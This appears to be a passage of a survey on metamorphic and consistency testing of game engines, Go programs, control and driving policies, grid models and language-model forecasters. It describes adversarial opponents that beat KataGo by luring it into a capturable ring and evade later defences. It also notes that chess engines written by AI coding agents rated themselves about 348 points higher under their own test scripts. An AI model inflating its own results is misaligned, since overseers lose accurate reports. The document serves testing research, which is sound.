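Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With a single node, which is equivalent to using the raw network, 12,800 of the 400,000 positions had a gap above 0.5. The number fell to 280 with 100 nodes, 120 with 400 nodes and fewer than 40 with 3,200 nodes, so even a small search removes most of the network's large errors.

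More search removes small gaps more slowly than large ones. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of gaps above 0.05 by a factor of 3, from 78,000 to 26,000, and the number above 0.25 by a factor of about 6.6. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of failures falls along a nearly straight line as search increases. If the trend for gaps above 0.05 continued, cutting their number to a hundredth of the 400-node count would take about 6,000 times as much search.

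Fluri and colleagues chose 400 nodes as a compromise between speed and strength. Leela already plays above human level at that setting, but a chess player could reasonably object that the search takes only a fraction of a second and that nobody relies on it for serious analysis. With 1,600 or more nodes, the researchers found no gaps above 0.75 after recommended moves, so the largest failures may be very rare at tournament settings.

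*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that search hides but does not remove. A developer who tests only the program's final moves would miss these failures, which could reappear whenever the program has too little time to search.

### Breeding worse positions

To find larger failures, Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic search. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much its evaluation differed from that of the same board rotated by 180°. The search then produced new boards from the high-scoring ones by exchanging pieces between pairs of boards and making random changes, such as moving a piece or replacing a knight with a bishop for both players. It restarted with new random boards after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had examined 50,000 boards in total.

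They ran this search three times against Leela with 1,600 nodes and compared it with a random sample of the same size.

| Gap | Random sample | Genetic search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 7,500 | 4,250 to 4,450 |
| Above 0.25 | 200 | 450 to 600 |
| Above 0.5 | 25 | 100 to 250 |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 40 to 100 |

Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times more failures, which matches the first run's 45 gaps above 0.75 against 5 in the random sample. The exact ratio is unreliable because the comparison group had only about five failures, but all three runs found many more large gaps. They also found fewer small gaps, possibly because the genetic search compared each board only with its 180° rotation, while the main test took the largest of seven gaps.

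### Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, which searches differently from Leela and examines many more positions. Stockfish 15.1 can evaluate positions with either a small, fast neural network called NNUE or a formula handwritten by chess experts. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the amount of search for each evaluation method until Stockfish scored about 50% in at least 1,000 games against Leela. This took about 81,000 nodes per move with NNUE and about 4.1 million with the handwritten formula.

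Playing such matches is safer than relying on published ratings, which depend heavily on the measurement method. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess engines written by AI coding agents, using Stockfish 18 as the opponent. Seven of the engines were rated an average of 348 points higher under their own test scripts than under the study's common measure. A player rated that far above an opponent has an expected score of about 88%.

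The next table shows the share of positions with a gap above 0.5. The last column comes from an extra experiment in which the handwritten formula had only as much search as NNUE.

| Check | NNUE, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 4.1 million nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour swap | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
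| Rotations and reflections | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

For NNUE, 0.9% of the colour-swapped positions is about 3,600 out of 400,000, compared with fewer than 40 for Leela. Much of this difference may come from the engines' evaluation scales. Leela's evaluations reach 1 or −1 only for forced checkmates, while Stockfish's indicate a certain win whenever its advantage is large enough. This stretches the gaps between Stockfish's evaluations, so Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two engines directly.

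At equal playing strength, Stockfish's older handwritten evaluation function was more consistent than its neural network. With equal amounts of search, the handwritten function lost this advantage and did much worse than the network on rotated and reflected boards. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

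In 2025, Martin and colleagues published a replication of an earlier metamorphic study of Stockfish and found a similar dependence on search. They varied the engine's version, the search depth and the kind of positions. The metamorphic relations exposed fewer problems on realistic positions and at greater depths. Some violations appeared only at particular depths, and the method stopped being effective beyond a certain depth. Martin and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

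This conclusion is compatible with thousands of proven evaluation errors, because a fault here means a mistake in the program's code. A search that stops early returns an approximation, which can differ between a position and its mirror image even if the code works as intended. A developer who investigates the violation may find nothing to repair, and a user can often remove it by letting the engine search longer.

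All these figures describe old versions. Fluri and colleagues tested release 0.29 of Leela, and Stockfish 18 came out on 31 January 2026, according to *Stockfish (chess)*. Stockfish has also played a newer engine, Reckless, in a championship final, which Kovaci replays in *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*. A stronger engine is not necessarily more consistent, so the 2023 rates should not be applied to newer versions or engines without repeating the tests.

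### Meaningless stones in Go

In 2022, Lan and colleagues ran Go tests based on a weaker kind of relation. No rule of Go guarantees that an added stone is irrelevant, so they used KataGo as the examiner to determine whether it was.

A stone counts as meaningless if adding it, with the same player still to move, changes the examiner's value by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stone must also lie in territory that clearly belongs to one side, where an extra move usually achieves nothing. The two-stone version adds one black and one white stone, each of which must be meaningless on its own.

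An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions of this kind, too many for the slow examiner. A simple inequality removes most of them. Let V be the examiner's value, v the tested program's value, s the original position and s′ the altered one. A successful attack needs v(s′) to differ from V(s′) by at least 0.5, while V(s′) may differ from V(s) by at most 0.1. Therefore

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

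The examiner has already calculated V(s), so checking whether this difference reaches 0.4 requires only the tested program's value for s′. The check eliminated more than 99% of the altered positions.

Lan and colleagues first attacked the raw networks of four programs, without search. By adding up to two stones to a position, they found a large value error in at least 98% of the games for every program, and a losing move in 92% to 97%. A game counts toward these figures if the attack caused even one failure in it. For KataGo's values, the attack evaluated an average of about 6,150 positions per game. Failures therefore exist in nearly every game, but most of the altered positions may not cause one.

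Search made the attack harder. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, KataGo with 25 simulations still made a value error in 17 games and chose a losing move in all 19. With 50 simulations, it made a value error in 11 games (58%) and chose a losing move in 13 (68%). Adding a single stone produced a losing move in only four games.

The networks were harder to fool on positions from games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, which the program won easily. Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games leave less room for error because the winner is obvious. They tested this by having KataGo play a smaller version of itself. When they handicapped the weaker player more heavily, the positions became harder to attack.

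### What depends on the examiner

In the experiment with search, the examiner was KataGo with 800 simulations and the tested program was KataGo with 50. The study could therefore count only failures that more search corrects. If extra stones misled KataGo in the same way at both settings, the attack would not detect the error.

Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after more thought and discussion. They also judged the losing moves, with the program's original choice as a hint. They could always see that the move was bad when the raw network had chosen it, but could confirm this in only 70% of cases when the program had used search. In the other 30%, the only evidence that the move loses comes from the examiner.

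Lan and colleagues noticed that the attacked networks often depended too much on the last move, which seems to explain many of the bad moves. Go networks receive the recent moves as well as the current stones, and an added stone becomes one of the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of each game record that ended with different moves, the one-stone attack's success rate against the raw network fell from 84% to 58% of the 19 games, and the two-stone attack's fell from 100% to 89%.

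Lan and colleagues also attacked a network that played NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures. The network had won all 1,000 of its games against a conventional program. In 10 of 20 games, they found positions where the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could recognize, so this experiment depended less on a superhuman judge.

### Opponents that steer the game

Lan and colleagues found positions that fool a Go program but could not make them arise in a game. Wang, Gleave and others instead trained an opponent to beat KataGo in full games. Lan and colleagues point out that the first version of this opponent won only under a scoring rule that counts dead stones left on the board, and would have lost under ordinary scoring.

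The published version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), does not have this weakness. In its main strategy, the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually notices the danger too late, and strong amateurs have learned to win the same way. The final score is enough to show that KataGo misplayed a game it should have won, so no examiner is needed.

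Developers and researchers have tried to fix the weakness by training programs on such positions, training them repeatedly against new attackers and changing the network's design. These defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat the programs, mostly with variations on the same ring. A Go program can therefore pass a test built from past failures and still be vulnerable to similar ones.

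### Language models evaluating chess positions

Song and colleagues applied similar tests to six language models. They published their study in December 2025 and revised it on 13 November 2026, reversing one of its main conclusions. The models scored seven sets of 500 items in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

The first version placed GPT-5.1 in the "top tier" for accuracy because its scores differed from Stockfish's by an average of 362 centipawns, the second-best result of the six. A knight or bishop is usually worth about 300 centipawns, so an evaluator with such an error would be of little use for choosing between reasonable moves. A few enormous errors may have raised the average, because scores for forced checkmates can run to tens of thousands of centipawns.

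The first version also called GPT-5.1 a "brittle specialist", accurate on ordinary positions but unstable when the board changed. That label depended on one test, rotation, where the model's average gap was 2,531 centipawns. Its average was below 300 in each of the other four tests. The revised version considers rotation separately, and GPT-5.1 is then the most stable of the six models. The table gives the averages in centipawns; lower is better.

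| Model | Difference from Stockfish | Colour-swap gap | Average gap, all five tests | Average gap without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 199 | 280 | 194 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 217 | 655 | 186 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 368 | 311 | 207 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 254 | 402 | 253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 777 | 640 | 586 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 786 | 719 | 637 |

All six models failed on rotation. Even for the best model, the two scores differed by at most 300 centipawns in only 53 of the 500 pairs. Models often wrongly called the rotated position illegal and gave no score. The averages excluded these pairs and so omitted most of the failures. The first version praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its rotation average of 627 centipawns, but that average covers only the pairs the model scored.

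The remaining four tests are not equally sound. The mirror test did not account for the castling problem described earlier, as the revised version acknowledges. Another test assumed that positions one move apart should have similar scores, but a single move can lose a queen. A third compared scores for positions given in formal notation and described in words. The colour swap is the most reliable test because it is an exact symmetry. GPT-5.1's scores on the colour-swap test differed by an average of 217 centipawns, so in a pair with that gap, at least one score was wrong by more than a pawn.

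Even this test is easy to misread. The first version's main example is a position in which White can capture Black's queen for nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it at +8,500 centipawns, and at −30,000 after the colour swap. The procedure specifies scores from White's viewpoint, and White loses a queen after the swap, so the negative sign is correct and the real gap is the difference in size, 21,500. Song and colleagues instead reported a difference of 38,500 and described it as a collapse from victory to defeat. Even with the correct gap, this one pair would contribute 43 centipawns to an average over 500 pairs.

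Stockfish was the reference throughout, but the first version gives its search depth as 10 half-moves in one place and 20 in another. The earlier experiments show that Stockfish's scores can change under a colour swap at shallow depths, so part of a model's measured difference from Stockfish may be due to Stockfish's error.

Song and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, such as boards with a pawn on the first rank. DeepSeek Chat refused to score 221 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to score 480. Refusals alone are hard to interpret, because a model that rejected every unusual position would get a perfect result here but fail the rotation test. A fairer measure would also count how often each model rejects legal positions that look equally strange.

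All six models date from 2025. Song and colleagues switched off Grok's extended reasoning because it made the model slow and expensive on chess positions. Even a hundred nodes of search removed most of Leela's large errors, so a model that works through the position before answering could produce quite different results.

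## Tests of control and planning policies

Unlike a chess engine, which gives each position a value, many control policies output only an action, such as braking or changing lanes. To test these policies, Eniser and colleagues use the relaxation test described earlier, which compares the outcomes of whole runs.

### Relaxations in three simulated games

They trained a policy for each of three games and chose by hand how to make the scenes easier or harder.

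| Game | Task | Easier scene | Harder scene | Average reward (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Reach the end of a two-lane road without a crash | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance | 21 (about 30) |
| LunarLander | Land on two legs on uneven ground | Lower the ground | Raise the ground | 175 (200) |
| BipedalWalker | Walk across rough terrain without falling | Smooth the terrain | Roughen the terrain | 302 (slightly over 300) |

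Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer, π-fuzz, collected test states through random play and kept only those that differed enough from the ones it already had. They then applied both forms of the relaxation test, the faster one comparing single runs that share a random seed and the slower one comparing estimated failure rates. Each harder scene differed from the test state by one small change, such as an extra car, because a policy that crashes in light traffic is unlikely to get through much heavier traffic.

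Highway is simple enough that Eniser and colleagues could calculate exactly which failures a perfect driver would avoid, and so count the bugs their tests missed. The table gives averages over eight 24-hour runs.

| Test in Highway | Bugs found | All bugs | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, failure rates | 553.2 | 588.7 | 94% |
| Relaxation, single runs | 71.2 | 79.8 | 89% |
| "Don't change decision", single runs | 40.3 | 79.8 | 51% |

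The 94% may be slightly too high, since some reports could be false alarms caused by noisy estimates. The totals differ because a single run reveals a bug only if the policy fails in that run. If a policy crashes in 20% of runs from a state where 5% is achievable, most single runs from that state still end safely.

The policy failed more often than necessary from over half of the roughly one thousand Highway states the fuzzer collected. This fraction does not measure how often the policy drives badly, because random play puts the car in unusual trouble and any avoidable risk counts as a bug, however small.

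Eniser and colleagues also tried the simplest possible test, which reports every failure as a bug. In LunarLander, they searched for a way to land from the states where the policy had failed and concluded that no policy could have avoided at least half of those failures. A developer who relied on this test would spend much of their time investigating failures that aren't bugs.

The number of bugs also depends on how the fuzzer chooses its states. In LunarLander, the single-run relaxation test found 59.1 bugs on average. When states were not required to differ from one another, it found 336.2, many of them close together. When the fuzzer used only random actions, instead of sometimes following the policy, it found 22.5. Bug counts for two policies are therefore comparable only if the tester uses the same settings for both.

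### Why checking one decision misses failures

The "don't change decision" rule compares only the policy's first action in the two scenes. Suppose a driving policy first keeps a steady speed in both heavy and light traffic, then makes a bad lane change in the light traffic and crashes. The rule misses the crash because the first actions match, but the relaxation test catches it because it follows both runs to the end.

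Every correct report from the rule is also a bug under the relaxation test. Both require the policy to succeed in the harder scene and fail in the easier one, but the rule also requires the first actions to differ. This extra condition made the rule miss about 31 of the 71 bugs in Highway. The comparison favored the rule, because Eniser and colleagues counted its correct reports and ignored its false alarms.

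Gross and colleagues applied the relaxation test to Cart Pole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tool, Gimitest, attaches to the two functions that most simulators of this kind use to start a run and advance it by a step, so a tester can change the starting state without rewriting the simulator. Gross and colleagues made the task easier by reducing the pole's initial lean and found over 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger lean but not from the smaller one. They give a count instead of a rate, so the result does not show how common such failures are.

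Their relaxation also needs the condition that the pole starts almost at rest, in which case a smaller lean is easier to correct. If the pole is already swinging back towards upright, the same swing from a smaller lean can carry it past the vertical and make it harder to balance.

### Planning tests that need no hand-made relations

In these games, someone had to decide what makes a scene easier. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut and colleagues (2023) instead calculate dominance functions from the description of a planning problem. They tested ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for all problems of a kind, on nine kinds of problem, including delivering packages by truck. Each policy could solve its problems from the normal starting state, so they looked for other states from which it failed or used a less efficient plan than necessary.

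The simplest test changes one feature of a state, runs the policy on up to ten altered versions and compares the costs. Another test shares cost limits between states, as described earlier. A combined test adds a short search and two conventional programs, one that improves the policy's plan and one that looks for a plan if the policy has none. It then shares any better limits these programs find.

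The table shows the percentage of test states that each method identified as bugs in six of the nine kinds of problem.

| Problem | Ten altered states | Shared limits, no search | Conventional programs alone | Combined test | All methods together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| MBlocks | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
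| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

The percentages include states from which the policy is already optimal, so a low percentage may mean that there are few bugs to find. But the differences within a row are large. In Gripper, comparing ten altered states found about an eighth of the known bugs. Eisenhut and colleagues limited the comparisons to ten because ASNets are slow to run, and they expect this test to do better with faster policies.

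The conventional programs alone found nearly as many bugs as the combined test in all six rows. Comparing states mainly saved time. In Transport and two other kinds of problem, search-based methods eventually found more bugs than shared limits plus a short search, but they needed more than half an hour to catch up.

The combined test did badly on one kind of problem, Blocks, where it identified 34.7% of the states as bugs while all the methods together identified 69.2%. A simpler method outperformed it there. This method tried every sequence of up to two actions and then let the policy take over, which often led to a better plan than the policy's own.

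### What justifies slowing down in the rain?

Many tests of driving software compare actions directly, using rules that human drivers know. The earlier example, slowing down by 25% in rain, is easy to test, but the percentage needs a justification.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a program that turns written rules into tests. One example rule requires a car to slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. To test it, the program adds a pedestrian to a photograph of a road and compares the speeds a driving model predicts for the original and altered images. Deng and colleagues used seven rules and 942 photographs to generate 3,846 new images, and found 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions in three models.

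The driver handbooks they cite support the direction of these rules but not the percentages. A New South Wales handbook advises drivers to slow down when pedestrians are close to the road, and a German one advises driving more slowly at night because drivers cannot see as far, but neither passage gives an amount. Irvine (2023) identifies this as a general problem with applying road rules to automated vehicles, since "slow down" does not specify a speed.

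Deng and colleagues also asked 64 drivers to judge the results, and the drivers considered most of the abnormal predictions meaningful. This is good evidence that people expect a car to slow down in such scenes, but it does not show that every competent driver would slow down by 30%.

Physics can justify a percentage under particular conditions. A car's braking distance is

v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ measures the grip between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Driving 25% slower multiplies v² by about 0.56. The braking distance therefore stays the same if rain reduces the grip to 56% of its dry value. If the grip falls only to 70%, slowing down by 16% is enough. A car that was already driving slowly enough for a wet road may not need to slow down at all.

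A weaker rule would require only that the car not drive faster in rain than in dry weather. This rule requires the policy to be monotone, so it needs increasing differences, which here means that the advantage of driving faster must not grow when the road becomes wet. This condition seems reasonable, since extra speed usually adds more risk on a slippery road.

A relaxation tests a driving policy without requiring the tester to know the right speed. A driver on a dry road can copy any manoeuvre that works on a wet one, because better grip allows the car to brake and turn at least as sharply. If the surrounding traffic behaves the same way in both conditions and a policy drives safely in the rain but crashes in the dry, the crash was avoidable, regardless of the car's speed in either case.

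Other driving tests require the output to stay the same. *DeepTest* (2017) checks that a model's steering does not change much when the weather or lighting changes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system, DeepRoad, based on the assumption that changes in weather should leave the outputs unchanged. This assumption makes sense for steering, because the car should follow the same lane in rain. For speed, it contradicts the 25% rule, so no model could pass both tests.

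*DeepTest* bases its tolerance on the range of the model's errors on the original images, so a less accurate model gets a more lenient test.

Some newer relations are harder to defend. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to steer the same way around an obstacle when the obstacle's size changes. But a car may have to swerve further to pass a truck than to pass a bicycle, so a good driver could fail this test. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations, such as slowing down when the tester adds a red light at an intersection. This makes it easier to produce many relations, but someone still has to check when each one holds.

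### From simulators to a physical vehicle

Most of this evidence comes from simulators or from altered images that a driving model processed without controlling a car. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, 2022) tested how simulated drones avoid obstacles. A thesis, *Validating autonomous driving*, applied metamorphic tests to two driving simulators and found critical bugs in both, so a violation in a simulated drive can come from the simulator instead of the policy.

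*MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested a small physical rover that drove indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second, following a road marked with coloured tape. A neural network steered it from camera images. The most effective test on the rover mirrored each image left to right and checked whether the steering command reversed. This relation is suitable for staying in a lane with a camera mounted in the middle of the vehicle, but it would not be suitable for overtaking where drivers may pass on only one side.

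Ayerdi and colleagues wanted to detect problems before the rover left the road. They set the alarm threshold 10% above the largest disagreement in seven normal laps, then applied the test to recordings that ended with the rover off the road.

| Cause of failure | Caught on circuit 1 | Caught on circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Digitally altered camera images | 18 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
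| Physical change, such as an obstacle or a covered line | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The mirror test raised no false alarms on normal laps of the first circuit and three on the second. It caught every faulty network, perhaps partly because it had more time to detect them. Rovers with faulty networks stayed on the road for an average of 40 seconds on the first circuit and 20 on the second, while the digitally altered images usually caused a failure within a few seconds.

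These results come from recordings of real driving, so they do not show whether an alarm would have let the rover stop in time. The mirror test did less well in a driving simulator, where it caught 43% of the failures caused by faulty networks, compared with 88% for a test that changed the image's contrast. For failures caused by simulated weather and changes in daylight, the mirror test caught 54%, while a competing method that detects unfamiliar images caught all of them. A relation that works well on one vehicle may therefore work poorly on another.

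### One power grid, several descriptions

Grid operators decide how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the grid's physical limits. Neural networks can approximate the answer faster than a conventional solver. The input file contains many arbitrary choices, such as row order and the numbers assigned to the grid's connection points. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tested whether these choices affect the result.

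The tests used 13 relations. Eight change labels or conventions, for example by renumbering the connection points or reversing the recorded direction of a power line. The other five change how the system is modeled but keep the same electrical problem. For instance, a tester can replace one generator with two half-sized generators at the same point and add their outputs before comparing the results. Adding a device that neither produces nor consumes power should also leave the results unchanged.

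Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tested 17 configurations, and every one violated at least six relations. With a tolerance a thousand times larger, every configuration still violated at least four. Only two of the configurations, Microsoft's GridSFM and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA, were trained models. The other 15 had random weights, so their results can show that a design does not guarantee consistency, but not how a trained version would perform.

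In a separate comparison on five grids, GridSFM stayed within the tolerance on one relation and LUMINA on four. The same models with random weights passed and failed the same relations. Training usually made the discrepancies larger, with median ratios of 7.5 for GridSFM and 6.2 for LUMINA. A network that returns almost the same answer for every grid can look consistent, so the smaller discrepancies do not mean that the random networks were better.

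Peng and Jagadeesan Nair traced much of GridSFM's problem to the software that prepares its inputs. The program selects some reference points partly by their number in the file, so renumbering the grid can change the selection. An indexing bug makes another step count arrays instead of connections. Two more features depend on row order or on the sign of power flows so close to zero that rounding can reverse it. In one test with renumbered connection points, replacing the affected features with matching values reduced the discrepancy by a factor of more than 500,000. Other relations still produced substantial discrepancies after the same replacements, and Peng and Jagadeesan Nair have not tested a repaired model.

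A discrepancy here proves that the model's answer depends on how the file is written. The answers may both be correct, because the power-flow problem can have several valid solutions. A developer could reply that the model is designed for one particular input format, but users would then need to know that format and convert their data to it.

Reordering rows in the input changed the cost implied by GridSFM's predictions by a median of 23.4% of the conventional solver's cost. For grids made of separate islands, changing the order of the islands and the reference points for their voltage angles shifted it by 51.3%. The predictions broke the grid's physical constraints and would need correction before use, so these figures don't measure what an operator would lose. But a utility that reorganized its database could get a very different starting point for the same grid. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair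 therefore recommend that benchmarks test each grid in several equivalent descriptions, since testing only one description cannot reveal this problem.

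## Tests of language models that forecast, judge and choose

To test a language model, the tester rewords a question, swaps the order of two options or changes one fact in a case. Usually only a careful reader can tell how the correct answers before and after the change should be related, whereas a conventional solver can confirm that renumbering a power grid leaves the electrical problem unchanged. The language model's output may be a value estimate, such as a probability or a score, or it may be a choice, in which case the model is a policy.

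### Why soundness is harder to guarantee in text

Many forecasting tests check whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Suppose a tester asks whether a candidate will win an election, and then whether somebody else will. If the authorities might cancel the election, both answers could be no, so the correct probabilities add up to less than 1. The test is valid only if the second question asks whether the candidate will fail to win, for any reason.

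Relations that seem certain can have exceptions. Fluri and colleagues require forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record never to rise from one year to a later one. But the official record became slower when athletics officials annulled Ben Johnson's 1987 time of 9.83 seconds for doping. Such reversals are rare enough that a large rise in the forecasts still points to an error.

Large tests need thousands of related questions, so researchers often have language models write them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had GPT-4o write the questions and then used another model query to reject groups that lacked the intended logical structure. If such a filter misses a faulty group, a good forecaster can fail the test. As forecasters make fewer real errors, these false alarms will make up a larger share of the reported violations.

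### Forecasts and legal decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 sets of forecasting questions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
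| Monotonicity over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each monotonicity question asked for forecasts of a quantity in five different years, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by each year. GPT-4's answers strongly violated monotonicity on 8 of the 50 questions (16.0%). The violation score depends only on the order of the five forecasts. Swapping two neighbouring years gives a score of 0.05, and a strong violation requires considerably more disorder.

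Bayes' rule relates the probabilities of two events A and B:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Bayes' rule requires that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(B) × P(A given B), since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4's rate of strong violations is 58.8% on this test and 10.9% on negation, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the scores use different scales. The negation score is the gap itself, while the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 0.04 already counts as strong. If a model's answers make the first product 20% and the second 15%, the score is about 0.22.

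In the same study, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. For each suspect, they created ten altered criminal records by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail with the original record but granted it with at least one worse record. The share of comparisons that failed may be much lower, because a single reversal was enough to count a suspect.

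The rule that an additional felony should not improve a defendant's chance of bail is a legal norm, not a mathematical result. If people with longer records returned to court more reliably, a purely statistical predictor might favour releasing them, but a court would still struggle to defend releasing someone because they had committed another felony.

Fluri and colleagues also tested a smaller language model, based on BERT, that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the verdict only when the model's predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight revealed instability that the random test had missed, flipping half of the "no violation" verdicts but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts.

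### Inconsistency as a guaranteed loss

Measuring inconsistency by how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite are from totaling 100% treats some very different errors as equal. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, while a second gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points. But the first forecaster's answers imply that the chance of the opposite is either 50% or 60%, while the second's imply that it is either 1% or 11%, an elevenfold difference.

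Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They treat each forecast as a price. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p earns ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite. The trader moves these prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The total profit is

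2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the event happens

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it does not

Raising p increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes the two amounts equal. That profit is

V = −2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

If b = 1 − a, the sum in the brackets is 1 and V is 0. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give V ≈ 0.010, and the trader moves them to about 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give V ≈ 0.057, more than five times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V is at least 0.01.

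V also bounds the forecaster's error. The logarithmic score rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. V is the smallest amount by which the trader's forecasts will beat the original ones on that score, whatever happens. Testers calculate the profit differently for other logical relations, but always in the same unit, so they can add the profits up.

The arbitrage measure can also detect errors that comparisons of two forecasts miss. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning the same election. Any two of these forecasts add up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies arbitrage to whole sets of forecasts for this reason and finds incoherence "common and often sizable". A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno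 de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when the forecasts fit no single probability distribution.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested several language models from 2024 on ten logical relations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, violated the negation rule in 58% of cases built from prediction-market questions and the rewording rule in 56%. It did better on the rule that an event cannot be more likely than one it implies, which it violated in 27% of cases.

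They then compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly arbitrage violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the forecasters. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly.

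| Check | Does always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P or Q = P + (Q without P) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P and Q = P × (Q given P) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

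A forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three checks this forecaster fails correlate most strongly with accuracy, possibly because forecasters who stay near 50% can satisfy the negation rule without knowing much about the events. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where one of these three checks has a correlation of only 0.20.

The study covered few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that making a particular model more consistent would improve its forecasts. There is some evidence that training a model to forecast better makes it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced arbitrage violations on this benchmark, although it did not target consistency.

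A model can also pass a negation test by giving low probabilities to both a conclusion and its opposite. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) analyses logic tests in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and then whether its opposite follows. Sometimes neither follows, so the only sound requirement is that the two probabilities add up to no more than 1. A model that gives 10% to both always passes, even when one of the conclusions does follow.

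### Newer forecasters

Rewording the instructions now seems to have little effect on average accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared four versions of a forecasting prompt on five models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's Brier score ranged from 0.159 to 0.165, and the other models' scores also varied by about 0.01 or less. It also asked each model for the probability of "no" as well as "yes". Combining the two answers brought the probabilities closer to observed frequencies for four of the five models, which suggests that the models lean towards "yes".

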